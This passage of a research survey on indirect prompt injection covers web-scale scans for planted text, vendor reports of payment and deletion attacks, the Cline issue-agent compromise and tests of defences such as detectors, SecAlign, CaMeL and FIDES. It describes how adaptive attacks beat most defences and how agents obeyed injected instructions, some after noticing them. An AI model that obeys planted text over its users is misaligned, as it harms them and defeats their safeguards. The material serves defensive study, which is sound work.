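About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, metadata, and the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. The share that visitors can't see rises to 87% when it includes text hidden in other ways, such as white letters on a white background. This is weak evidence of bad intent, since a message meant for machines doesn't need to be visible to people.

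Khodayari and colleagues also report that 99% of the instances directly tell the model to replace its task, and they recommend that defences look for this first. The finding is partly circular, because many of their search phrases were variations on that instruction. A search like this would miss many of the emails that worked in Microsoft's contest, which read like ordinary office correspondence. The researchers call their count a lower bound and list other things they would have missed, including disguised wording, other languages, text in images, and pages that show the planted text only to AI visitors.

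### Why prevalence is not risk

An agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about three times a year. Whether it then followed the planted text would depend partly on the model. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of these 5,200 trials (1.6%).

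Small open-weight models complied with the injected instructions most often, in 8% of trials where they received the page as plain text. Closed-weight models complied in 0.6% of trials across all formats. In six trials, a model recognised and mentioned the injection but still complied.

The page's format affected compliance at least as much as the choice of model did. Compliance was 3.9% for plain text and 0.2% for the server's complete response. The researchers think this is because converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden. However, about a quarter of the trials with complete responses ended in an error because the page was too long for the model, and those failures aren't evidence of resistance.

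Some of the trials probably could not have succeeded, because the model would not have received the injection. Half of the instances in the collection are in headers, and only one of the four formats, the complete response, includes headers. How far this lowered the average depends on how many of the 100 injections came from headers.

Multiplying the two rates gives about one summary that follows planted instructions for every eight million random pages. This number is close to useless as an estimate of risk. The models in these trials had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary, and most of the planted texts contain instructions for nothing worse. But agents choose pages by following search results and links, not at random, and an attacker can try to influence both. One well-placed page may also reach thousands of agents, some of which can spend money or run commands.

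Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, where agents presumably do much of their reading. Job listings and shopping were exceptions, with elevated rates even on some very popular sites. In both categories, someone gains if an agent prefers one candidate or product to another.

### Google's scan and the question of growth

Google published its own scan in April 2026. It used Common Crawl too, so the two studies are not fully independent.

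Google's team found that most pages containing typical injection phrases were written by people who want to explain or prevent prompt injection. To filter these pages out, the team first searched for known phrases, then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and finally had people review the results. Khodayari and colleagues had a similar problem and rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches.

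The remaining cases were mostly mild. Google describes pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that sends agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on a visitor's machine. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

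Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that rate continued, the number would triple in a year, since 1.32⁴ ≈ 3. But Google gives no absolute numbers. The rise could be from 2,500 cases to 3,300 or from 25 to 33. In the second case, one person copying a text onto eight more pages would account for all of it.

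In the other study, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they had found affected in October 2025. Of the copies from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, which shows that many injections stay up for a long time. It doesn't show whether the total number is growing, because the study missed any page whose owner had removed the injection before October 2025.

Traps for agents are rare on the open web, at one page in 124,000, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with them.

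### Reports from companies that sell protection

Security companies also look for planted text in the data their products collect. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler have published such findings, and all three sell protection against the attacks they describe.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Whoever built it had labelled the hiding methods in the code.

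This attacker has a clear financial motive and an advantage over most people who plant text. An advertiser who submits a page for review knows that the reviewer will read it and roughly what task the reviewer has, whereas a blind attacker has to hope that an agent comes by. Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in its heading but later says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use, so the page is evidence of an attempt.

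Unit 42 describes twelve other cases and grades them by the attacker's intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. It therefore rates a page that tells visiting agents to delete their databases as "critical", even if agents are unlikely to obey. Attempts at data destruction make up 14.2% of Unit 42's findings, but Google's opinion of similar commands makes that figure less alarming. The percentages also need some caution because Unit 42 gives no total alongside them and puts attempts to get past content moderation at 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart.

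Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten live sites that Forcepoint found in April 2026. One of them, which asks agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also on Unit 42's list. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon, and describes a sequence that ends with an agent carrying out a real action. The ten examples document only the beginning of that sequence, and Sewani names no victim. At least one site may be part of a hacking exercise rather than an attack, because it asks assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden string in such exercises.

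The two campaigns in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* look more purposeful. According to Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, the first targeted coding assistants. The attacker set up a documentation site for a fake Python library, with hidden text meant to make the assistant pay. SC Media reports that Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories belonging to sites with similar requests for small payments. The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text describing the copy as legitimate. SC Media calls this impersonation unsuccessful.

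In both campaigns, the attackers first tried to raise their sites' search rankings. A higher ranking makes an agent more likely to find the site, which addresses the blind attacker's main problem. A calculation based on random pages therefore can't describe the risk from such a site. A small payment is also a sensible goal for an attacker, since a user who has allowed an agent to spend money might approve or overlook it.

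### The attack on Cline

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, has a much fuller public record, including the company's own account of what went wrong. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to respond to issues, the bug reports and questions that people post in a project's public GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands. The agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared part of the build system with the process that published Cline's releases, so someone who controlled the agent could reach the publishing credentials.

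In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes finding this weakness and trying to tell the company. Cline published its own account, *Postmortem* (2026), and the official advisory is GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026), an outside investigator, reconstructed the events from public archives with the help of an AI tool.

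| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness privately | Khan, Cline |
| 28 January | Someone posts an issue containing planted instructions | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release process fails in suspicious ways | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the weakness; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong credential | Khan, Cline |
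| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working credentials, and Khan informs Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline assures Khan that it has revoked every credential | Khan |
| 17 February | Someone uses the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline | Cline, GitHub Advisory Database |

The unauthorised version was the ordinary Cline command-line program with one addition that installed OpenClaw, the agent that LivePI tested. This release was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity flagged it about 14 minutes after it appeared, but Cline did not publish a corrected version until late that morning, California time.

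### What is established about the Cline case

Cline's post-mortem and the advisory agree that, in the last step of the attack, someone used a stolen credential to publish the package, whose contents and timing are known. The post-mortem also confirms that the issue agent was vulnerable and that the credential had been exposed.

The connection between the planted issue and the stolen credential is an inference. The advisory doesn't explain how the attacker got the credential. Cline's post-mortem describes how an attacker could have reached it through the agent. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" but isn't certain that the attacker used it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" did. The Hacker News (2026) states that "this is exactly what happened", though the same article says nobody knows who was responsible.

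Bargury recovered the deleted issue from an archive, which is good evidence that somebody attacked the agent on 28 January. It doesn't prove that this attempt yielded the credential, or that the same person published the package 20 days later. Both are probably true, though, because the timing fits, the nightly failures came just after the issue, and the thief used the same credential that the weakness had exposed.

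The planted issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, so the attacker could not have been acting on the article. But Khan had been testing the weakness on a public copy of the repository. Bargury noticed that the wording of the real attack closely followed those tests and concluded that the attacker had found them there.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which attackers beat least often in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but in Khan's tests it followed the planted instructions every time. Part of the reason may be that Cline's software inserted each issue's title into the agent's own instructions, so a stranger's words reached the model as part of its assignment, much as strangers' group-chat messages did in OpenClaw. The Arena instead measured how well the model resists text in a tool result.

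In the final failure, which had nothing to do with AI, Cline's staff deleted the wrong credential and relied on a management page that wrongly showed no active credentials. If they had revoked the right one on 9 February, or checked again after the anonymous warning, nobody could have used it on 17 February. Cline has since changed how it publishes, so that a release no longer depends on a long-lived credential of this kind.

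### How much harm there was

StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version. A post that LWN picked up in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reported these as 4,000 compromised machines. The number of downloads can exceed the number of machines, because automated build systems fetch packages repeatedly and one person may download the same version several times.

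The number of downloads also says little about the attack itself. The security company Socket, in a report that the AI Incident Database collects, gives Cline's usual traffic as around 90,000 downloads a week. Eight hours of that would be

90,000 × 8 / 168 ≈ 4,300.

So the count is about normal for Cline on a morning. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is better evidence that the package took effect.

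The people affected got a program they hadn't asked for, OpenClaw. It is legitimate software, and a researcher at Endor Labs pointed out that the package installed it without starting its background service. Cline reported no evidence that users' data had leaked. The advisory rates the severity as low, which fits what the package did. Bargury thinks the severity is as high as it gets, which fits what the thief could have done with the same credential, such as publishing a program that stole passwords from everyone who downloaded it. Khan had feared a worse attack, because the weakness also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which has millions of installations. Cline replaced those credentials in time.

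Nobody has explained why the thief installed nothing beyond OpenClaw. Bargury found that the account behind the planted issue had probed another company's test repository the day before, and he suspects a bug bounty hunter. Some LWN readers thought the attack was a joke. The harm was small mainly because of the attacker's choice, rather than Cline's precautions.

### What goes unrecorded

The scans cover only the public web. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, which excludes most social media, and Google has left social media for a separate study. Common Crawl also does not contain private email, which the plant seller uses to reach the mail assistant. An attack like EchoLeak would not appear in any of these scans, and outsiders cannot search other people's mailboxes for one.

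Investigators can also lose the evidence that connects a text to its consequences. The planted issue in Cline's repository kept its original title for about five minutes before someone closed it and renamed it "user error". Bargury could recover the original title weeks later only because an archive records public activity on GitHub. If the same instructions had arrived by email and the recipient had deleted the message, investigators might have found a stolen credential with no explanation, and they would probably have recorded an ordinary theft.

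Companies also have reasons not to disclose losses. A firm whose agent paid a false invoice may prefer to absorb the loss quietly, especially if the amount is small, like the payments in the first campaign that Zscaler described. A public database that relies on published reports will therefore contain few such cases. It covers Cline's case in detail partly because Khan had been watching the repository for weeks and wrote about it, and because the package changed users' machines in a way that monitoring software could detect.

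People are least likely to notice a successful attack when it only shifts an agent's judgement. Khodayari and colleagues found about 1,500 texts that promote a product, a source or a job candidate. If one works, a shopper buys a slightly worse product or an employer interviews a different applicant. Neither has any reason to suspect the agent, so no one would report an incident, however often this happened.

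## Tests of defences that train the model or filter its input

Before the plant seller's email can influence the mail assistant, a program has to fetch it and a model has to read it. The program can mark the email as untrusted or send it through a separate detector, and the developer can train the model to disregard instructions in it. None of these defences changes what the agent can do, so an attacker whose email gets past them can still misuse any of the agent's tools.

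### Marking and training

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tried three ways of marking untrusted text, such as an email (*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, 2024). Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character. Encoding converts it into another notation, which a capable model can still read. For each method, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey marked text.

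They tested the marks on 1,000 documents containing a simple attack that tried to make the model answer with a single keyword. Without protection, the attack worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo more than half the time. When the model was summarising documents, delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo, but not GPT-4, much worse at its ordinary work.

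Google DeepMind later tried inserting a marker after every eight characters of the emails that Gemini reads. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of typical attack phrases, and it would probably work less well in some languages. The markers apparently did little to help the model identify where the text came from, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that style affects a model more than labels do.

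*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, proposes training a model to follow the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict. It compares a model without this training to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The first version had three ranks and used GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the scheme to five ranks.

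*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of answers. For a prompt x that contains an injection, one answer, y₊, does what the user asked and the other, y₋, does what the injection asked. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the user's answer more strongly than the original did. Nobody has to rate the answers, because the right one is known in advance.

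On Llama3-8B-Instruct, SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8%. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later reported that attacks with full access to the model broke defences of this kind. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports success rates of up to 85% to 95% for such attacks on SecAlign and two related defences.

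Training also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect ranks gives more influence to anything labelled with a high rank. OpenClaw and Cline's issue agent both gave strangers' words too high a rank, so a model trained this way would have been more likely to obey them.

### Detectors and layers

A detector is usually a small model that classifies each tool result as harmless or malicious before the agent reads it. It requires no change to the agent, so it is the easiest of these defences to add.

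Two detectors rely instead on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the email. If the model doesn't return the key, the email probably contains instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and attributes any tool call that occurs in both runs to the email. DataSentinel's developers reported that it missed almost no attacks. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) retested DataSentinel and found that its special training barely helped against a known attack. The trained detector also missed a new attack far more often than the untrained model did.

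Companies combine several of these defences. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) describes the layers around Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. Fixed rules clean up web addresses, limit which tools can run one after another and require the user to confirm some actions. Google also uses trained classifiers and prompted language models to look for attacks, and trains Gemini to ignore them. When staff, outside researchers or automated attackers find a new attack, Google adds it to a catalogue, generates variants and uses them to update the layers. The fixed rules are the fastest to update because they need only a new setting.

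Gavish writes that this training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would give their combined failure rate only if they failed independently. In the hardest level of Microsoft's email contest, 17% of teams beat all four defences together, whereas multiplying the shares that beat each one separately gives 4.5%. Some teams were better than others, and an innocent-looking email that gets past one defence may well get past the next.

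### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Most of these defences did well in their developers' tests, which used fixed attacks or generic search programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, ten of which are meant to protect against injection, with attackers who could adapt. They tested seven of those ten by running an automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. The search had access to the agent's output and, where there was a detector, its verdict and confidence score.

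| Defence | User tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Adaptive attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
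| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The three other injection defences did no better. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, but the search succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Attacks worked in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model on examples of injections, and against DataSentinel. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from misusing a model, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time.

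GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without a defence. A new detector tested only on that model and attack would therefore have scored perfectly even if it did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that marking untrusted text adds no robustness, but in their own tests spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They ran only one search per scenario and expect that more searching would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, so spotlighting may only delay an attacker.

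The measured delays were short. On Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, the highest median among the seven defences. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence and at most 110 with one. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. The search program succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people tried. The contest's success rates per submission are hard to interpret because participants earned points for shortening an attack that already worked, so one discovery could produce many successes. The rate was often higher against a defended agent than against the same agent undefended, but this probably doesn't mean that the defence made the agent easier to attack.

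### Whether real attackers have these advantages

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and asked whether a successful attack exists. They did not try to measure how hard the defences are to break.

Some of the access that Nasr and colleagues allowed is nevertheless easy to get. Anyone can download PIGuard or PromptGuard and read the confidence scores, and an attacker who subscribes to a product can have a program make a hundred attempts on their own copy. A real attacker mainly lacks the exact scenario, including the user's request and the other content the agent will read. Nasr and colleagues did not try the successful texts on other people's tasks, so their rates overstate, by an unknown amount, how often an email sent to a stranger's assistant would succeed.

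That amount may be small, because CAISI's experiment and the automated searches on GPT-5 suggest that practice with a model largely makes up for not knowing the exact task.

The column for the fixed attack is the better guide to what a blind attacker could do, and most of the defences did little on Gemini even against that attack. Only PIGuard and MELON stopped it completely. With PIGuard, the agent finished about half as many of its users' tasks as it did without a defence.

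### A larger training set and a weaker agent

Developers often run an automated attacker against a model, collect every attack that works, and train the model on the collection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reported that training on a larger collection could leave an agent easier to hijack than training on a smaller one.

The research behind this is by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer collected 4,282 working attacks and PISmith 7,132. They then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three attacks that had not been part of the training. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B and used two training methods. One rewards the agent for good outcomes, and the other has it imitate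 correct behaviour. These are the numbers of tasks hijacked, out of 40, by whichever of the three attacks worked best:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. The claim about size therefore depends mostly on the first row. If the two collections were equally good, a gap as large as 19 against 11 would occur about one time in ten. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are not typical.

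The proposed mechanism is more convincing than the headline claim. An attack program is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, the reward does little to make it try others. Both programs also reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could earn this reward by changing capital letters. Suppose attackers have ten tricks, and a model learns to resist each one that appears in its training. Training on seven thousand attacks that use only two of the tricks would leave the model vulnerable to the other eight, while training on five hundred that use six would leave it vulnerable to four.

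To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick in each successful attack and measured how well the tricks collected so far accounted for attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own attack program, which earns an extra reward for a trick not yet in the collection, reached about 0.60. Its collection for Qwen was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and the program produced the most robust agents in all four settings, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

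Nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause. But their explanation is consistent with Ye and colleagues' view that models resist injection by memorising known attacks. If He and colleagues are right, the value of the 75% increase in synthetic data generation that Gavish reports at Google depends on whether the variants differ in more than wording.

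### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose one email in 100,000 is malicious. A detector catches every malicious email and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Of the 99,999 harmless emails, about 100 will set it off, so there are about 100 false alarms for each real one. In general, if π is the share of malicious items, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

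dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a detector catches every attack and flags 0.1% of harmless inputs. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, about 1% of the inputs it flags will be attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) argues for this reason that a detector's false alarm rate matters more than its overall accuracy.

A user who receives 100 emails a day would get a false alarm every ten days and a real attack about every three years. If the detector blocks what it flags, the user loses about 100 genuine emails for every attack stopped. That may be tolerable if blocked emails go into a folder that someone checks, as with spam, but less so if an agent silently leaves out an invoice. If the detector only warns, the user can rescue the genuine emails, but will soon learn that about 99% of the warnings are false and may start dismissing them all, including the real one. Warnings are therefore better sent to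 a trained reviewer, or to a second and slower check, than to the user.

Blocking is easier to justify where attacks are common. If one item in 1,000 is malicious, half of the same detector's alarms are real. Automated ad reviewers and agents that read public bug reports may face attacks this often.

Few detectors have a demonstrated false alarm rate as low as 0.1%. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on harmless tool results from two simulated workplaces and found rates from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the results in AgentDojo, including a notice that a password had been updated. An agent reads several results per task, so these false alarms would have stopped 60% of the tasks. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless results, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate as high as about 0.16%.

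Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that detectors have particular trouble with harmless text about security. One detector that did almost perfectly on its standard test flagged about a third of such texts, so an IT department could expect more false alarms than a business that rarely handles text about security.

A good score on one benchmark also did not reliably predict a good score on another. With each detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA and 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA. The best detector in both workplaces, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on input that looked like tool results and on none of the benchmarks. It caught 82% of the attacks in one workplace and all of them in the other. Liu used only fixed attacks and regards these detection rates as upper bounds.

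Blocking a real attack can still stop the agent from finishing the user's task, because the detector usually discards the whole tool result, including the facts the user needs. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, an agent under attack finished 44% of its users' tasks without a defence and 26% with PromptGuard.

### Fewer successes without a guarantee

The best results of 2026 are much better than those of 2025. The full method of He and colleagues also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. An adaptive search with up to 248 attempts per task hijacked the open model GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5% of the 40 difficult tasks before this training and in 10% afterwards. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. However, the attacker was fairly weak, because it ran on a model with four billion parameters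 and had no instructions tailored to the defence.

The large companies' models have improved too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It also reports that the only public adaptive attack program rarely succeeds, even against the previous generation of models. An attacker who relies on published attacks is therefore unlikely to succeed against these models.

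Attackers have improved as well. *PISmith* (2026) reports a 95% success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5-nano, on a benchmark where every fixed attack failed. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from teams of cooperating agents and tested it on 100 scenarios. It succeeded even against the models that had looked robust in the contest, and every model became easier to attack as the attacker's own model became more capable. An unchanged defence may therefore become less effective as attackers gain access to better models.

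The test differs from a real attack in two ways. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model may be more likely to carry out than a theft. The test also ran with the protections outside the Gemini models switched off, so the results don't show how often an attack would get through all of Google's defences.

These defences can stop many careless attackers and force a determined one to make more attempts, but no test has established how many attempts it takes to break them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* concludes that a defence that eventually fails under repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". That may be acceptable for the mail assistant if the worst outcome is an offer of plants at the top of a list. If the assistant can also pay invoices, its developer needs a limit that still holds after an attacker has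 fooled the model.

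## Tests of defences that restrict what the agent can do

Some defences assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what the agent can do. For example, a mail assistant that is blocked from emailing strangers can't send the user's inbox to an attacker the user doesn't know.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current models, so they propose agents that can do less. The defences built on this idea differ mainly in how much they reduce the agent's usefulness.

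### CaMeL: planning before opening the mail

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model act without ever reading untrusted text, and to leave that reading to a second model that can't act. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts work together. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to summarise today's emails and send the summary to a colleague, Ana.

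1. A planning model receives the request and nothing from the mailbox. It writes a short program: fetch today's emails, have them summarised, send the result to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the emails, stores them in a variable, and attaches labels that record where each email came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the emails to a reading model, which has no tools. This model reads the plant seller's email along with the rest and writes a summary. The interpreter stores the summary in a second variable, again with labels. The planning model never sees the contents of either variable.
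4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that inspects the tool call and the labels on its data and either allows or denies the call. A policy might require that Ana's address came from the user, and that Ana is allowed to read the emails behind the summary.

If the seller's email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, only the reading model reads it. That model can't forward anything, but it can still write a misleading summary.

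*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results of earlier steps. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can't depart from a plan made using only the user's instruction and other trusted information. CaMeL provides this guarantee and also enforces a policy on the data in every tool call. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

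The policies matter as much as the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, finds that in a two-model agent without labels, an injection can't add a tool call but can make the reading model copy private notes into a reply the plan was already going to send. Labels allow a monitor to catch this, but by themselves they don't cover information that leaks through the plan's choice of branch. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close that gap, but the analysis doesn't model that mode.

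*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues also describe its drawbacks as comparatively modest, but results for a related system, FIDES, suggest that the drawbacks of such defences can be much greater.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft. Each piece of data has one label for trust and one for secrecy, which lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines two texts x and y, the result is untrusted if either text is, and its permitted readers are

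readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Two basic policies use labels that record who may read the data and whether it is trusted. The agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. It hides untrusted results behind variable names, so the model can pass an email on without reading it. The model can also open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policies then block many actions.

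Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. These are the shares of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
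| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the three rows come to 84%, 42% and 50%. The paper's headline result, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares the last two. If a company switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES, its completion rate would fall by 34 percentage points. About 24 of those points were lost even with the policies switched off, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names. That part of the loss should shrink as models improve. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

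The figure of zero successful attacks also needs some qualification. AgentDojo's checks counted three successes against FIDES with policies, which the researchers reclassified after examining each one. Some of the cases they excluded, across all the agents, were attacks that only altered a text and actions that the policies allowed. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attacks use. A company would have to decide what to distrust without knowing in advance which kinds of data attackers would use.

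FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means the agent can't copy secret data where an outsider can read it. An outsider could still infer something about the data from which actions the agent takes.

### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers don't need a labelling system to apply the same idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, describe six patterns:

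| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the attacker controls only the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads any data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about the attacker's own document |
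| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted text only by a variable's name | The text in the variable |
| Code-then-execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Whatever the system derived from the prompt before removing it |

Map-reduce suits the mail assistant's original job of listing the emails that need an answer today. A separate model call for each email returns yes or no, and an ordinary program compiles the list. The plant seller can still get their own email onto the list but can't remove a colleague's deadline from it, and removing a deadline was the attacker's goal in one of the Arena's scenarios.

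Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under human supervision or another reliable check.

Meta credits Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) but widens the third property, sending data out, to include any change of state. Meta's rule therefore also covers the attack in which a calendar invitation turned on a boiler.

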